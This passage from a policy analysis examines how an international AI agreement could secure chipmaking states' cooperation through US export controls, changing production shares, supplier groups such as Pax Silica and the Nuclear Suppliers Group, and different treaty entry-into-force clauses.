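In 1982 a Dutch court refused to enforce an American export ban on a Dutch company. That June, the Reagan administration had extended its controls on oil and gas equipment bound for the Soviet Union to cover foreign subsidiaries of American companies and foreign users of American technology. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, then refused to deliver seismic instruments to a French buyer who meant to send them to the Soviet Union. In September the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver them, finding that international law gave the United States no jurisdiction over the sale. Britain and France also ordered companies to fulfil contracts that the United States had banned. President Reagan lifted the controls in November, after the allies agreed to work on a common policy on trade with the Soviet bloc.

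The United States has more leverage today than it did in 1982, when the disputed goods were mostly turbines and pipeline parts that European companies could supply themselves. ASML needs light sources from San Diego. Even if a Dutch court ordered ASML to deliver a machine, it could not order an American plant to supply parts for the next one. Washington would probably win an open dispute over exports, but it would then have to rely on the same Dutch government to enforce the controls.

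Enforcement without local help has already failed once on a large scale. In 2024, four years after the American ban, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC die. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. More than two million dies reached Huawei, according to outside estimates. The American rule covered those dies from the start, but nobody independent at the factory was checking who would end up with them.

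### How long the rules would last

US export controls can take effect within weeks. The Commerce Department published rules on December 2, 2024, and companies had to comply with the restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by December 31. Congress has exempted export controls from the usual public comment requirement and from most court review, and the House version of the MATCH Act keeps these exemptions.

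US export rules can end as quickly as they begin. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced worldwide limits on AI chip exports, and the Trump administration scrapped them in May, before companies had to comply. The Trump administration also blocked sales of NVIDIA's H20 processor to China in April 2025, then agreed in the summer to allow them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. That August it cancelled the standing permission that let Samsung and SK hynix ship American tools to their Chinese plants, and later replaced it with annual licences. A government deciding whether to halt its own AI development would be unwise to rely on rules that change this often.

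A statute would be harder to reverse. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the bill as Congress's first major attempt to put export controls into law instead of leaving them to each administration. The article also suggests that the controls would be nearly permanent, but the House text expires after five years, and MIRI's draft agreement would probably have to last much longer.

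Heavy use of the rules would also give foreign companies a reason to remove American technology from their products. In 1999 Congress put communications satellites under the export rules for weapons. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space began selling satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. American manufacturers lost sales, and in 2013 Congress let the president relax the rules. Removing American technology from chip tools would take longer, because a company would have to replace both the parts and the chips inside them. ASML would probably need 5 to 10 years to replace the EUV light source alone. The rules would therefore lose little force in an agreement's first years, but they could be much weaker after ten.

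### Which treaty duties the rules could carry out

Even a permanent rule with full allied support would cover only some of the duties suppliers would have under an agreement. The table compares the duties in a draft like MIRI's with what the United States could do alone.

| Duty | What US rules could do | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deny AI chips and HBM to non-parties | Most of it, because the factories use American tools | Checks at the factory to catch false buyers |
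| Deny chipmaking tools to non-parties | Most of it, if Washington ended the Dutch and Japanese exemptions | Dutch and Japanese officials to enforce the ban |
| Count chips as factories make them | Require companies to report as a condition of a licence | Inspectors with a right to enter and verify |
| Cap production | Threaten to withhold tools and spare parts | Any direct authority over a foreign factory's output |
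| Limit chips going to American buyers | Nothing, because shipments to the United States are imports | A domestic law, and proof that would satisfy China |

American officials have sometimes gained access to foreign plants through bargaining. Companies in China that wanted standing permission to import American tools had to agree to on-site reviews. TSMC or ASML might accept something similar in exchange for an easier licence. But this would admit only US officials, the host government would have to tolerate their visits, and the company could end the arrangement by giving up the licence. An international agency would still need Taiwan or the Netherlands to grant it the right to enter a plant in Hsinchu or Veldhoven.

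US export rules are an even weaker substitute if China joins the agreement, because China would need proof that the United States was not buying chips in secret, and the United States would itself be issuing the licences. If China stayed outside the agreement, this problem would disappear, and US rules could do most of what the remaining members wanted from suppliers. The claim that only the United States needs to ratify is therefore more plausible for an embargo against China than for an agreement that includes it.

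### Whether the threat makes allies more willing to ratify

The threat of American export controls can make ratification more attractive by making refusal more expensive. Suppose an AI agreement would cost ASML €3 billion a year in sales. If ASML could otherwise trade as it does now, the Dutch parliament would want at least €3 billion in compensation. But if the MATCH Act's restrictions were about to cost ASML €8 billion a year, and ratifying the agreement would lift them, ASML would be €5 billion a year better off with ratification than without it.

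The history gives this some support. Dutch ministers took over the licensing of the two older DUV models after the US had restricted them. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 23 June 2026, the same week the Dutch government was lobbying there against the bill. The threat evidently did not stop the two governments from cooperating, though signing a declaration is a much smaller concession than giving up sales.

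Dutch opposition seems to have hardened as the threat became more credible. In September Jetten was confident of a compromise with President Trump, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026). By December, with the bill linked to the defence budget, both parliament and cabinet had turned to Congress directly. Ministers can change an export licence quietly and call it their own policy, but a treaty needs a public vote in the Dutch parliament, where members have just insisted that Washington must not dictate to them. The agreement would probably also need EU authorisation, in which the five governments that backed the Dutch on 30 November would have a say.

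The threat probably makes allied export controls more likely and ratification less likely, at least while Congress is still considering the bill. That could change if Washington offered relief in exchange for ratification. Using the December 2024 exemption as a model, the United States could apply its own rules to allied chips and tools from the day the agreement took effect, and exempt each ally once it had ratified. The agreement could then start without waiting for every supplier, and no ally could gain by delaying.

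The MATCH Act as introduced would be a poor basis for such an offer. Under the bill, officials *may* lift the restrictions on an ally that has matched the American controls, but they *shall* reimpose them if the ally later weakens its own. A Dutch government that complied could therefore not be sure of getting anything in return. The bill also treats China as a country of concern whatever China does, so if China joined an AI agreement and accepted inspections, American officials would still have to refuse it DUV machines until the law expired or Congress changed it.

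## Production moving away from the required states

A list of required parties that fits the chip industry when ministers sign an AI agreement may no longer fit it when the last state ratifies. American officials can rewrite an export rule when chip production moves, but governments would find it harder to change the list, because some parliaments would already have voted on it.

The effect of moving production depends on where it goes. Suppose Taiwan, South Korea and the United States are all required parties. If TSMC shifts work from Taiwan to Arizona, the required parties control as much production as before, but Taiwan has a weaker claim to a veto and the United States a stronger one. If Korean companies package more of their memory in Malaysia, and Malaysia joins voluntarily, members still control that work, but the list of required parties omits a state that could disrupt it. Members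 lose control over supply only when production grows in a state that stays outside the agreement, which China might do.

Company announcements are a poor guide to these movements because they describe *announced capacity*, which is what a company has promised to build, rather than *working capacity*, which is what its machines can process today. Output also depends on *yield*, the share of finished chips that work.

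### From one required state to another

TSMC's planned spending in the United States has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). At the ceremony for the fifth phase on 4 December 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion, which formal statements do not yet include. The plans allow for at least six chip factories and possibly more than ten. The one now operating reached volume production of 4-nanometre chips near the end of 2024.

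TSMC's second Arizona factory should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company planned to begin installing machines there in late 2026 and in the third factory in September 2027. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports that in July 2026 it promised at least four more factories for 2-nanometre chips. TSMC has not said when 2-nanometre production will begin in Arizona. Yield does not seem to be the obstacle, since The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030* reports that TSMC expected Arizona's output to rise 1.8-fold in 2026, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan.

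Taiwan's share will fall more slowly than these plans suggest, because TSMC is also expanding at home. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that a new 3-nanometre factory should open there in the first half of 2028. TrendForce (2025) forecast in March 2025 that Taiwan's share of advanced capacity would fall from 71 per cent in 2021 to 58 per cent by 2030. TrendForce's *TSMC Expands US Investment to US$165 Billion* (2025) put the American share in 2030 at 22 per cent, below the 28 per cent that SemiMedia attributes to TrendForce.

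TrendForce's forecast of 58 per cent covers a broader range of chips than the Stimson Center's figure of 90 per cent for Taiwan, so the two figures do not show that Taiwan's share of AI processors will fall from 90 to 58 per cent. At 58 per cent, Taiwan alone could still block an agreement with a 50 per cent threshold for logic chips.

Other companies' American plants are further behind. Samsung announced a logic factory in Taylor, Texas, in 2021 and hoped to open it in 2024, but postponed the start to 2026. Micron expects the first wafers from its new Idaho factory in mid-2027 and from New York around 2030. SK hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from 2028, though the memory inside would still come from South Korea.

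Japan has two routes to making leading-edge logic chips. Rapidus made its first 2-nanometre prototypes in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027, but a prototype does not show what yield a factory can reach. TSMC's plan to make 3-nanometre chips at its second plant in Kumamoto is more likely to succeed, because the company already makes them in volume in Taiwan.

### To states whose ratification is not required

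The new factories in India and Europe are mostly for older kinds of chip. Tata Electronics is building a plant in Dholera, in western India, for 28-nanometre and older generations. A TSMC joint venture in Dresden should start production in 2027, and its most advanced process will be in the 12-nanometre class. Germany might have had a plant for newer chips, but in July 2025 Intel cancelled a €30 billion project in Magdeburg that the government had offered to subsidise with almost €10 billion.

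Southeast Asia matters more for AI chips because of packaging. Malaysia already receives a large share of South Korea's HBM exports, and Micron is adding HBM packaging in Singapore. Neither country could supply the memory by itself, but either could refuse to let inspectors count the finished stacks. Singapore and India have both signed the Pax Silica declaration, according to the Stimson Center. That makes them more likely to cooperate with an agreement Washington supported, though the declaration requires much less of them than limits on AI would.

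### To China

China's advanced logic capacity is growing, but its processes are still generations behind TSMC's. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-produced process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for NVIDIA's Rubin. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reported that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with this SMIC process found progress in density but a large gap in efficiency.

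SMIC's revenue is a weaker sign of progress in AI chips. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, a Global Times article (Ma, 2026), reports that revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But the "AI-related" products that SMIC credited for beating its forecast were power, controller and specialty memory chips, which are used alongside AI processors or in other equipment.

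Memory is the bottleneck, and China is now trying to produce it despite low yields. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of the year, with yields of 20 to 30 per cent compared with about 70 per cent at SK hynix. At those yields, CXMT would have to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK hynix to sell the same number. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E also performed more like HBM3, the previous generation.

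China's lithography depends heavily on foreign parts. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use. SMIC is testing one that the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng co-developed. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that this machine's projection lenses come from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If so, the lenses reached China indirectly, and the machine's makers may struggle to get enough of them for a production line.

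China has EUV prototypes. In December 2025 journalists reported that engineers in Shenzhen, some formerly at ASML, had built a complete machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. In autumn 2026 the startup Langdao Silex unveiled a light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. The light source produces 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, while ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China will have a viable machine within a decade. One of them, the engineering professor Ahn Jin-ho, suspects that Beijing publicises such prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless.

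| What the forecast covers | Source and date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's share of advanced capacity | TrendForce, March 2025 | 58% by 2030 |
| US share of advanced foundry capacity | TrendForce, March 2025 | 22% by 2030 |
| US share of advanced capacity | TrendForce estimate in SemiMedia, undated | About 28% by 2030 |
| SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | SemiAnalysis, 2025 | 80,000 wafers a month in 2027 |
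| NVIDIA's lead over Huawei in usable HBM | Epoch AI, 2026 | From 73 times as much in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 |
| Chinese-made advanced lithography machines | Epoch AI, 2026 | Probably after 2030 |
| Viable Chinese EUV machine | Experts in Jo, October 2026 | Doubtful before 2036 |

If these forecasts are right, South Korea's control over outsiders is likely to weaken first, and the Netherlands' control over EUV last. A list of required parties could therefore become outdated for one step of production before another.

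### What moves factories, and what a treaty would add

Chip companies are already moving production, without an AI treaty, because governments pay them to move and penalise them if they don't. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $59 billion, two thirds of it in grants and loan guarantees for chip factories, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. A newer round offers $874 million for packaging, memory and other bottlenecks, though so far only in letters of intent.

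Tariffs also encourage companies to build plants in the United States. In the January 2026 trade agreement between the United States and Taiwan, Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide $250 billion in credit. The Stimson Center notes that companies can avoid certain American tariffs only by investing in production in the United States. While a plant is under construction, its owner can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of those tariffs, and up to 1.5 times once it is complete. This gives companies a reason to announce large plants early.

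The US government wants domestic factories to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of President Trump's term in January 2029. Taiwan has called a different target, moving 40 per cent of its own chip capacity to the United States, "impossible". Fear of a war over Taiwan gives governments and customers another reason to want factories outside Taiwan. TSMC's largest customers for advanced chips are also American.

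Inspections under an agreement would add little to the existing pressures on chipmakers to move production. A leading-edge factory costs around $20 billion, and even a hundred resident inspectors would probably cost only tens of millions of dollars a year. A company that feared for its trade secrets might still prefer a country without inspectors, but it would gain nothing by moving to another member with the same rules.

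Output caps could matter much more, depending on how negotiators wrote them. If each country had its own quota, TSMC would have a reason to build wherever a quota was unused. A single cap for all members would remove that incentive but make production outside the agreement more valuable. TSMC could hardly move production to a non-member state, because members would refuse to supply the new plant with machines. The greater danger is that a new producer would emerge in a non-member state, as happened in Brazil under the tin agreement.

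A long wait for chipmaking states to ratify could weaken the control over supply that the condition is meant to secure, because outsiders would have years of warning before an embargo. They could use that time to hire engineers and stockpile memory and lithography machines, as CXMT and YMTC have done with DUV machines. An agreement that took effect quickly would avoid this risk.

### Does denial speed up substitution?

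Critics of export controls say that denial guarantees customers for a country's own chipmakers, and there is good evidence of increased effort. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices, partly because American sanctions have left Chinese AI companies with few other suppliers. CXMT's HBM is even clearer evidence, since buyers would have little reason to pay more for a worse product if they could order freely from SK hynix. Huawei has also brought its next AI processor forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026).

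Defenders reply that these efforts may not succeed. McGuire calculated in 2025 that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's plans for 2026 included a new chip weaker than its best existing one. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind NVIDIA until at least 2030, mainly because SMIC cannot buy the machines it needs for denser chips. Both forecasts rely partly on the companies' published plans, so they are not fully independent. Huawei's accelerated schedule could also narrow the gap a little.

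Nobody can know how fast China would have advanced without controls. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, according to Reuters, perhaps before Washington restricted sales of advanced HBM that December. China was also subsidising its chip industry long before the controls. The observers in Ma's article say the shift to domestic chips is now irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. If they are right, a treaty embargo would do little to increase China's effort, which would weaken the critics' case against one.

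On balance, denial increases an outsider's effort but still delays its success, probably through 2030 for advanced logic and for less time for memory.

However, keeping outsiders behind NVIDIA is not enough for an AI agreement. If members stopped improving their own chips, an outsider could catch up without advancing any faster. A weak industry can also produce enough chips to be dangerous. The roughly 240,000 Huawei processors that use Chinese-made HBM in 2026 each have about half an H100's processing power, so together they could in principle reach the training ceiling in MIRI's draft in under three hours.

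### A list fixed in 2026

A hypothetical production step led by state A shows how a list can go out of date. In 2026 A has 90 per cent of world output, B has 6 per cent and several small producers share the other 4 per cent. Negotiators require ratification by every state with at least 15 per cent, so only A is on the list for this step. Six years pass before all the states required for the various steps have ratified, and A's share falls to 60 per cent. In the table, shares change steadily and world output grows by 20 per cent a year from 100 units.

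| Year | A | B | Small producers | World output | Output outside A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 90% | 6% | 4% | 100 | 10 |
| 2028 | 80% | 13% | 7% | 144 | 29 |
| 2030 | 70% | 21% | 9% | 207 | 62 |
| 2032 | 60% | 28% | 12% | 299 | 119 |

In 2032 A still belongs on the list, because no agreement could cover half of the output without it. But the list wrongly omits B, which passed the 15 per cent mark during 2028. If A alone had joined, the agreement would take effect with control over 60 per cent of output instead of the 90 per cent negotiators had counted on. Outsiders would make 119 units a year, more than the whole world made in 2026.

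The consequences depend on whether B is a party to the agreement. If B is already a required party because of another production step, as the United States might be, the agreement covers 88 per cent of output, and only the balance of power between A and B has changed. Coverage is the same if B has joined voluntarily, although B could have stayed out without stopping the agreement from taking effect. If B stays outside, it can sell 84 units a year to anyone.

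In this example, A's share falls by five percentage points a year, more than three times the rate TrendForce forecasts for Taiwan. But the assumed growth in output is low for AI chips. According to The Standard, TSMC projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 80 per cent a year. With growth that fast, even a modest loss of share would leave outsiders with a large and fast-growing supply.

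### Keeping the list current

A single recalculation two years after signature would not have added B, which had only 13 per cent in 2028. Reviews every two years would have added it in 2030. But B would gain a veto after other governments had ratified, and it could demand major concessions in return for its consent. One compromise is to give a newly listed state twelve months to ratify, after which the states that had already ratified could vote to bring the agreement into force without it. Reviews should stop once only one required state has yet to ratify, so that the conditions do not change at the last moment.

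Drafters could also let required status expire, as the northern states' veto in the Pacific tuna convention did after three years. A date alone would be risky for chips, because if A's status lapsed in 2030, the agreement could start without 70 per cent of production at that step. It would be safer to end A's required status once its share had stayed below half for a year, which on the same trend would happen in 2035. A state that opposed the agreement could still block it until then, so a fixed date should trigger a vote among the ratifying states instead of an automatic start. The date could reflect how long others would need to replace the supplier, perhaps five years for HBM and ten for EUV machines.

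Limits on moving chipmaking tools would slow the relocation of production. An EUV machine weighs well over a hundred tonnes and needs ASML's engineers to install it, so nobody can move one secretly and put it to use without help. MIRI's draft already requires the Executive Council to approve equipment sales between members. That rule should also cover a company that moves a machine between its own factories, since such a move isn't a sale. Taiwan has a related policy for technology. Officials said in late 2025 that TSMC's overseas plants must stay two generations behind its plants at home.

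A complete ban on moves between members would go too far, because new factories in Arizona and Kumamoto reduce the damage that a blockade of Taiwan could do, and inspectors can count chips there as well as in Hsinchu. Members could notify the inspection agency of such moves and need its consent only for transfers to non-members. Limits on tools would have to apply provisionally from signature, or companies could move whatever they liked while parliaments debated ratification. These limits would not stop engineers from taking their knowledge elsewhere, as some former ASML staff evidently did.

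### If a required state leaves

A required party could ratify, let the agreement take effect and then withdraw. Under the ordinary rules, the agreement would continue without that party. If drafters instead made the agreement end automatically, because the remaining members might no longer control a vital step in chipmaking, they would give every required party a second, permanent veto, which it could use whenever it wanted better terms.

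A better rule would keep the agreement in force and change members' obligations to one another. The departing state would give twelve months' notice, and inspectors would stay in its factories until it left. Deliveries of new chipmaking machines would stop on the day it gave notice, and servicing would stop when it left. American nuclear cooperation agreements usually let the United States demand the return of equipment and material if the partner breaks certain promises, but removing an EUV machine from a factory would be impractical without the host government's help. Members would have to rely on ending servicing instead.

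The remaining members would meet within sixty days of the notice to decide whether to suspend their own production caps. Duties that did not depend on the departing state, such as registering data centres, would continue either way. If the Netherlands left, the remaining members could not block sales of ASML's machines directly, so they would have to withhold the Zeiss mirrors and American light source that the machines need.

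These rules should apply to any member with a large share of production when it leaves, whether or not it was a required party at the start. In the example, B was never on the list, but if it left in 2032, inspectors would lose access to 84 units of production a year, more than eight times what all producers outside A made when negotiators drew up the list.

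## Supplier groups and other ways to bind chipmaking states

The rules for adding, replacing and losing required parties get complicated because one clause both sets the date the agreement starts and secures the suppliers' cooperation. Governments could secure that cooperation separately. Nuclear exporters have coordinated their sales since 1975 without a treaty of their own, and researchers have proposed similar arrangements for AI chips.

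### The Secure Chips Agreement

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import large numbers of advanced AI chips only if it met international safety standards. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, sets out the plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would write standards for the largest training runs and monitor whether countries met them. A country that fell short would lose access to the chips, but could regain it by correcting the problem.

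Belfield thinks the agreement needs only five active members: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Other countries could join by adopting the standards. China would probably stay outside because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. Each member would regulate its own AI developers, track its chips and refuse large exports to countries that the agency had not cleared. In return, it would keep its access to new chips, and no "compute haven" abroad could undercut its rules by offering developers laxer ones.

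The ban on exports to outsiders would come last of four phases:

1. Every advanced AI chip gets a unique identifier, and companies report each transfer to a registry.
2. Each company that handles a chip signs for it, so that the last recorded holder is responsible if the chip goes missing. Auditors make random checks from factories to data centres.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. One would reveal roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message, and another would make it slow down or stop without regular approval.
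4. Members withhold the chips from countries that have not accepted the agency's safeguards.

The registry could start with reports from just six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. TSMC is Taiwanese and the rest are American, so two governments could set it up under their own laws while treaty talks continued.

The plan also covers far fewer products than MIRI's draft, which would restrict advanced chips of every kind. Belfield cites an estimate that the covered chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. These shares understate the cost to chipmakers because AI chips are so expensive.

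The larger problem is that the penalty falls on buyers, while sellers are the hardest to bind to an AI agreement. Nobody can punish Taiwan by withholding TSMC's chips. Suppliers could punish one another, since TSMC needs ASML's engineers and ASML needs American light sources, but the plan does not rely on this. Belfield expects the five to cooperate because they worry about dangerous AI and Chinese capabilities and value their ties with Washington. Those motives have sustained export controls aimed at China, but they would be weaker in an agreement that included China and limited sales to everyone.

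### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, offers members more than access to hardware. The name recalls President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which led to international cooperation on civilian nuclear power. The United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute over 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, would form the core. Most other states could join if they accepted three commitments:

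- Safety regulation: each member makes sure that frontier AI developed or used on its territory meets common standards against catastrophic risks.
- Benefit-sharing: the members that gain most from AI help the others, especially poorer countries.
- Non-proliferation: members use export controls, and security against the theft of AI models, to keep dangerous systems out of non-members' hands.

The benefits could include cheap access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training or cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software. A central organisation would write the standards, and each state would put them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check the results. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a country collect chips and models as benefits and then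 leave with them.

Chipmaking states would again get little they don't already have. The Netherlands and South Korea are rich, so they would probably pay for the benefits rather than receive them. But the proposal does offer allies a say over export controls, which they have been asking for. O'Keefe suggests that allies may want to formalise their cooperation on these controls, with procedures to restrain the most powerful members from acting alone. Dutch ministers who object to the MATCH Act might give up some ASML sales in exchange for a real say.

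The model for a supplier group is COCOM, through which the United States and its allies coordinated their exports to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. COCOM had no treaty. Members agreed on lists of sensitive goods, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item usually needed the others' consent. Each member's own officials enforced the controls, and they could be deceived. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine used false export papers to sell the Soviet Union machines for shaping submarine propellers.

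China is as much of a difficulty for O'Keefe's proposal as for the Secure Chips Agreement. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be members, but concedes that China would seriously weaken the arrangement if it built its own chip industry and stayed outside. Neither proposal could therefore replace a US-China agreement, though a supplier group might operate alongside one.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement

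The Nuclear Suppliers Group works alongside a treaty in this way. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The following year, seven exporting countries began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. The group now has 48 member governments, which decide by consensus. Each applies the group's guidelines through its own export laws, with no legal duty to the others.

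The NPT took effect five years before the Nuclear Suppliers Group first met, so it did not depend on exporters organising first. France helped found the group but did not join the NPT until 1992. This informal group therefore secured some cooperation from a major supplier that had refused to ratify the treaty. That is the best evidence that an AI agreement could start without every chipmaking state. But France had already promised to act as if it were a party to the NPT, and a government that rejected the aims of an AI agreement would be much harder to recruit.

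The group has also bent its rules for political reasons. In 2008 its members agreed, at American urging, to let India buy nuclear fuel and reactors even though India had never joined the NPT. China has built additional reactors for Pakistan, arguing that contracts made before it joined the group in 2004 allow this. Other members objected but had no court to take the dispute to.

A chip group would need fewer members, but each defection would do more damage. Belfield notes that the sensitive goods on one of the nuclear group's lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas several steps in chipmaking have only one. A supplier group also would not solve the problem of inspections. Nuclear inspectors get their access from agreements with the IAEA, and the exporters' guidelines give inspectors no right to enter any site.

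The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded COCOM in 1996, shows the limits of consensus. Its 42 members maintain common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, including some chipmaking equipment. Any member can block a change to the lists, though none can veto another's exports. Russia, a member, has blocked many proposed additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Other members have responded by introducing the same controls separately. In September 2024, for example, the United States restricted exports of quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking tools, with exemptions for countries that had adopted equivalent rules.

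A chip suppliers' group that included China and worked by consensus could struggle to update its control list whenever a new kind of processor appeared. Its members could instead let technical experts update the list unless a majority of governments objected. A government that lost such a vote might leave, but the list would stay current.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the United States started in December 2025, is the nearest existing equivalent of a chip suppliers' group. Seven countries, including Japan and South Korea, signed its declaration at the outset, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*. The Netherlands took part without signing. It joined on 23 June 2026, when the foreign ministry announced the move, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Despite ASML Dispute, Netherlands Joins U.S. AI Alliance 'Pax Silica'*.

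By the end of that week Pax Silica had 24 members, as *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reported. Tom's Hardware and Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) between them name 23:

- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- Europe: the European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom
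- the Middle East: Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates
- the Americas: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and the United States

Taiwan is not on the list, but on 27 January 2026 its representatives and their American counterparts signed a joint statement endorsing the declaration's principles (Taipei Times, 2026). Focus Taiwan (2026) describes Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant" and reports that a deputy minister attended the June summit. This is a useful compromise over Taiwan's status, but China is not part of Pax Silica, so it did not have to accept the compromise.

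Pax Silica's members have promised very little. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reports that the European Commission has confirmed the declaration is a political statement with no legal force. The Dutch government took on no binding restrictions or compulsory payments, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*.

Ten members also signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, which proposes five working groups and defines the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect. The signatories included Japan, South Korea and the United States, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The Netherlands did not sign, but 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reported that it was likely to do so within the week. The declaration contains no common list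 of controlled goods or binding system of export controls.

Pax Silica's purpose is a bigger obstacle than its lack of legal force. It exists to protect its members' supplies of chips, minerals and energy, mainly by reducing their dependence on China, so that they can build more AI. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said at a summit in June that there was "no ceiling to technology". Nearly three dozen countries at the summit endorsed a separate statement favouring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Under an AI agreement like MIRI's, many of the same governments would have to limit AI development jointly with China.

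Some of its tools might still be useful. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids for a cargo-verification system that would start in Panama and use cryptography to confirm what a shipment contains. A similar system could help inspectors follow AI chips between countries. The department expected to spend up to $50 million, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had received a contract. China would also need a role in running such a system to trust the results. Its foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by criticising closed, exclusive "small circles" in AI.

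### Three ways to write the main treaty

A supplier group could deny chips to outsiders, but inspections and production caps would still need binding commitments. Drafters could obtain those commitments with three kinds of clause. In each, Annex 1 lists Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and the United States and China must ratify as AI developers.

- Supplier treaty first: "This Agreement enters into force 30 days after the United States and China have ratified it, provided that the Supplier Agreement is in force for every participant in Annex 1."
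- Conditional duties: "This Agreement enters into force 30 days after the United States and China have ratified it. The production caps apply once every participant in Annex 1 has joined."
- Waiver: "This Agreement enters into force 30 days after the United States, China and every participant in Annex 1 have ratified it. Participants that have ratified may waive the requirement for a missing supplier and apply the Agreement among themselves, if they include the United States and China."

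A separate supplier treaty would be shorter and narrower than the main agreement, and so easier for a parliament to approve. It could also avoid putting Taiwan and China in the same treaty. Suppliers could start counting chips while the US Senate was still debating the main agreement, but they would be taking on burdens without knowing whether the two developers would ever accept limits. They would probably insist that their treaty expire if the main agreement did not follow within a few years.

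Naval powers have tried making a duty conditional on other states' acceptance. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit the guns on new battleships to 14 inches, provided that Japan and Italy accepted the limit by April 1937. If either refused, the limit would rise to 16 inches. Japan refused, and the United States put 16-inch guns on its next battleships. The rest of the treaty took effect anyway. The condition protected the signatories from being outgunned, but it let Japan loosen the rule for everyone without joining.

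The best precedent for a waiver is the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. Its conditions for taking effect included ratification by every state in the region, but a government could waive them for itself when it ratified. By 1969 the treaty was in force for eleven states, enough to set up an agency to run it. The last state to ratify, Cuba, did so in 2002, so the waivers let the treaty start more than thirty years earlier. However, some of the most important states were not bound for much of that time. Brazil and Chile ratified without waiving the conditions and took on no obligations until 1994. The rubber agreement's members, by contrast, decided at a joint meeting in 1997 to start without the missing importers, which left less doubt about who was bound.

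### If only South Korea is missing

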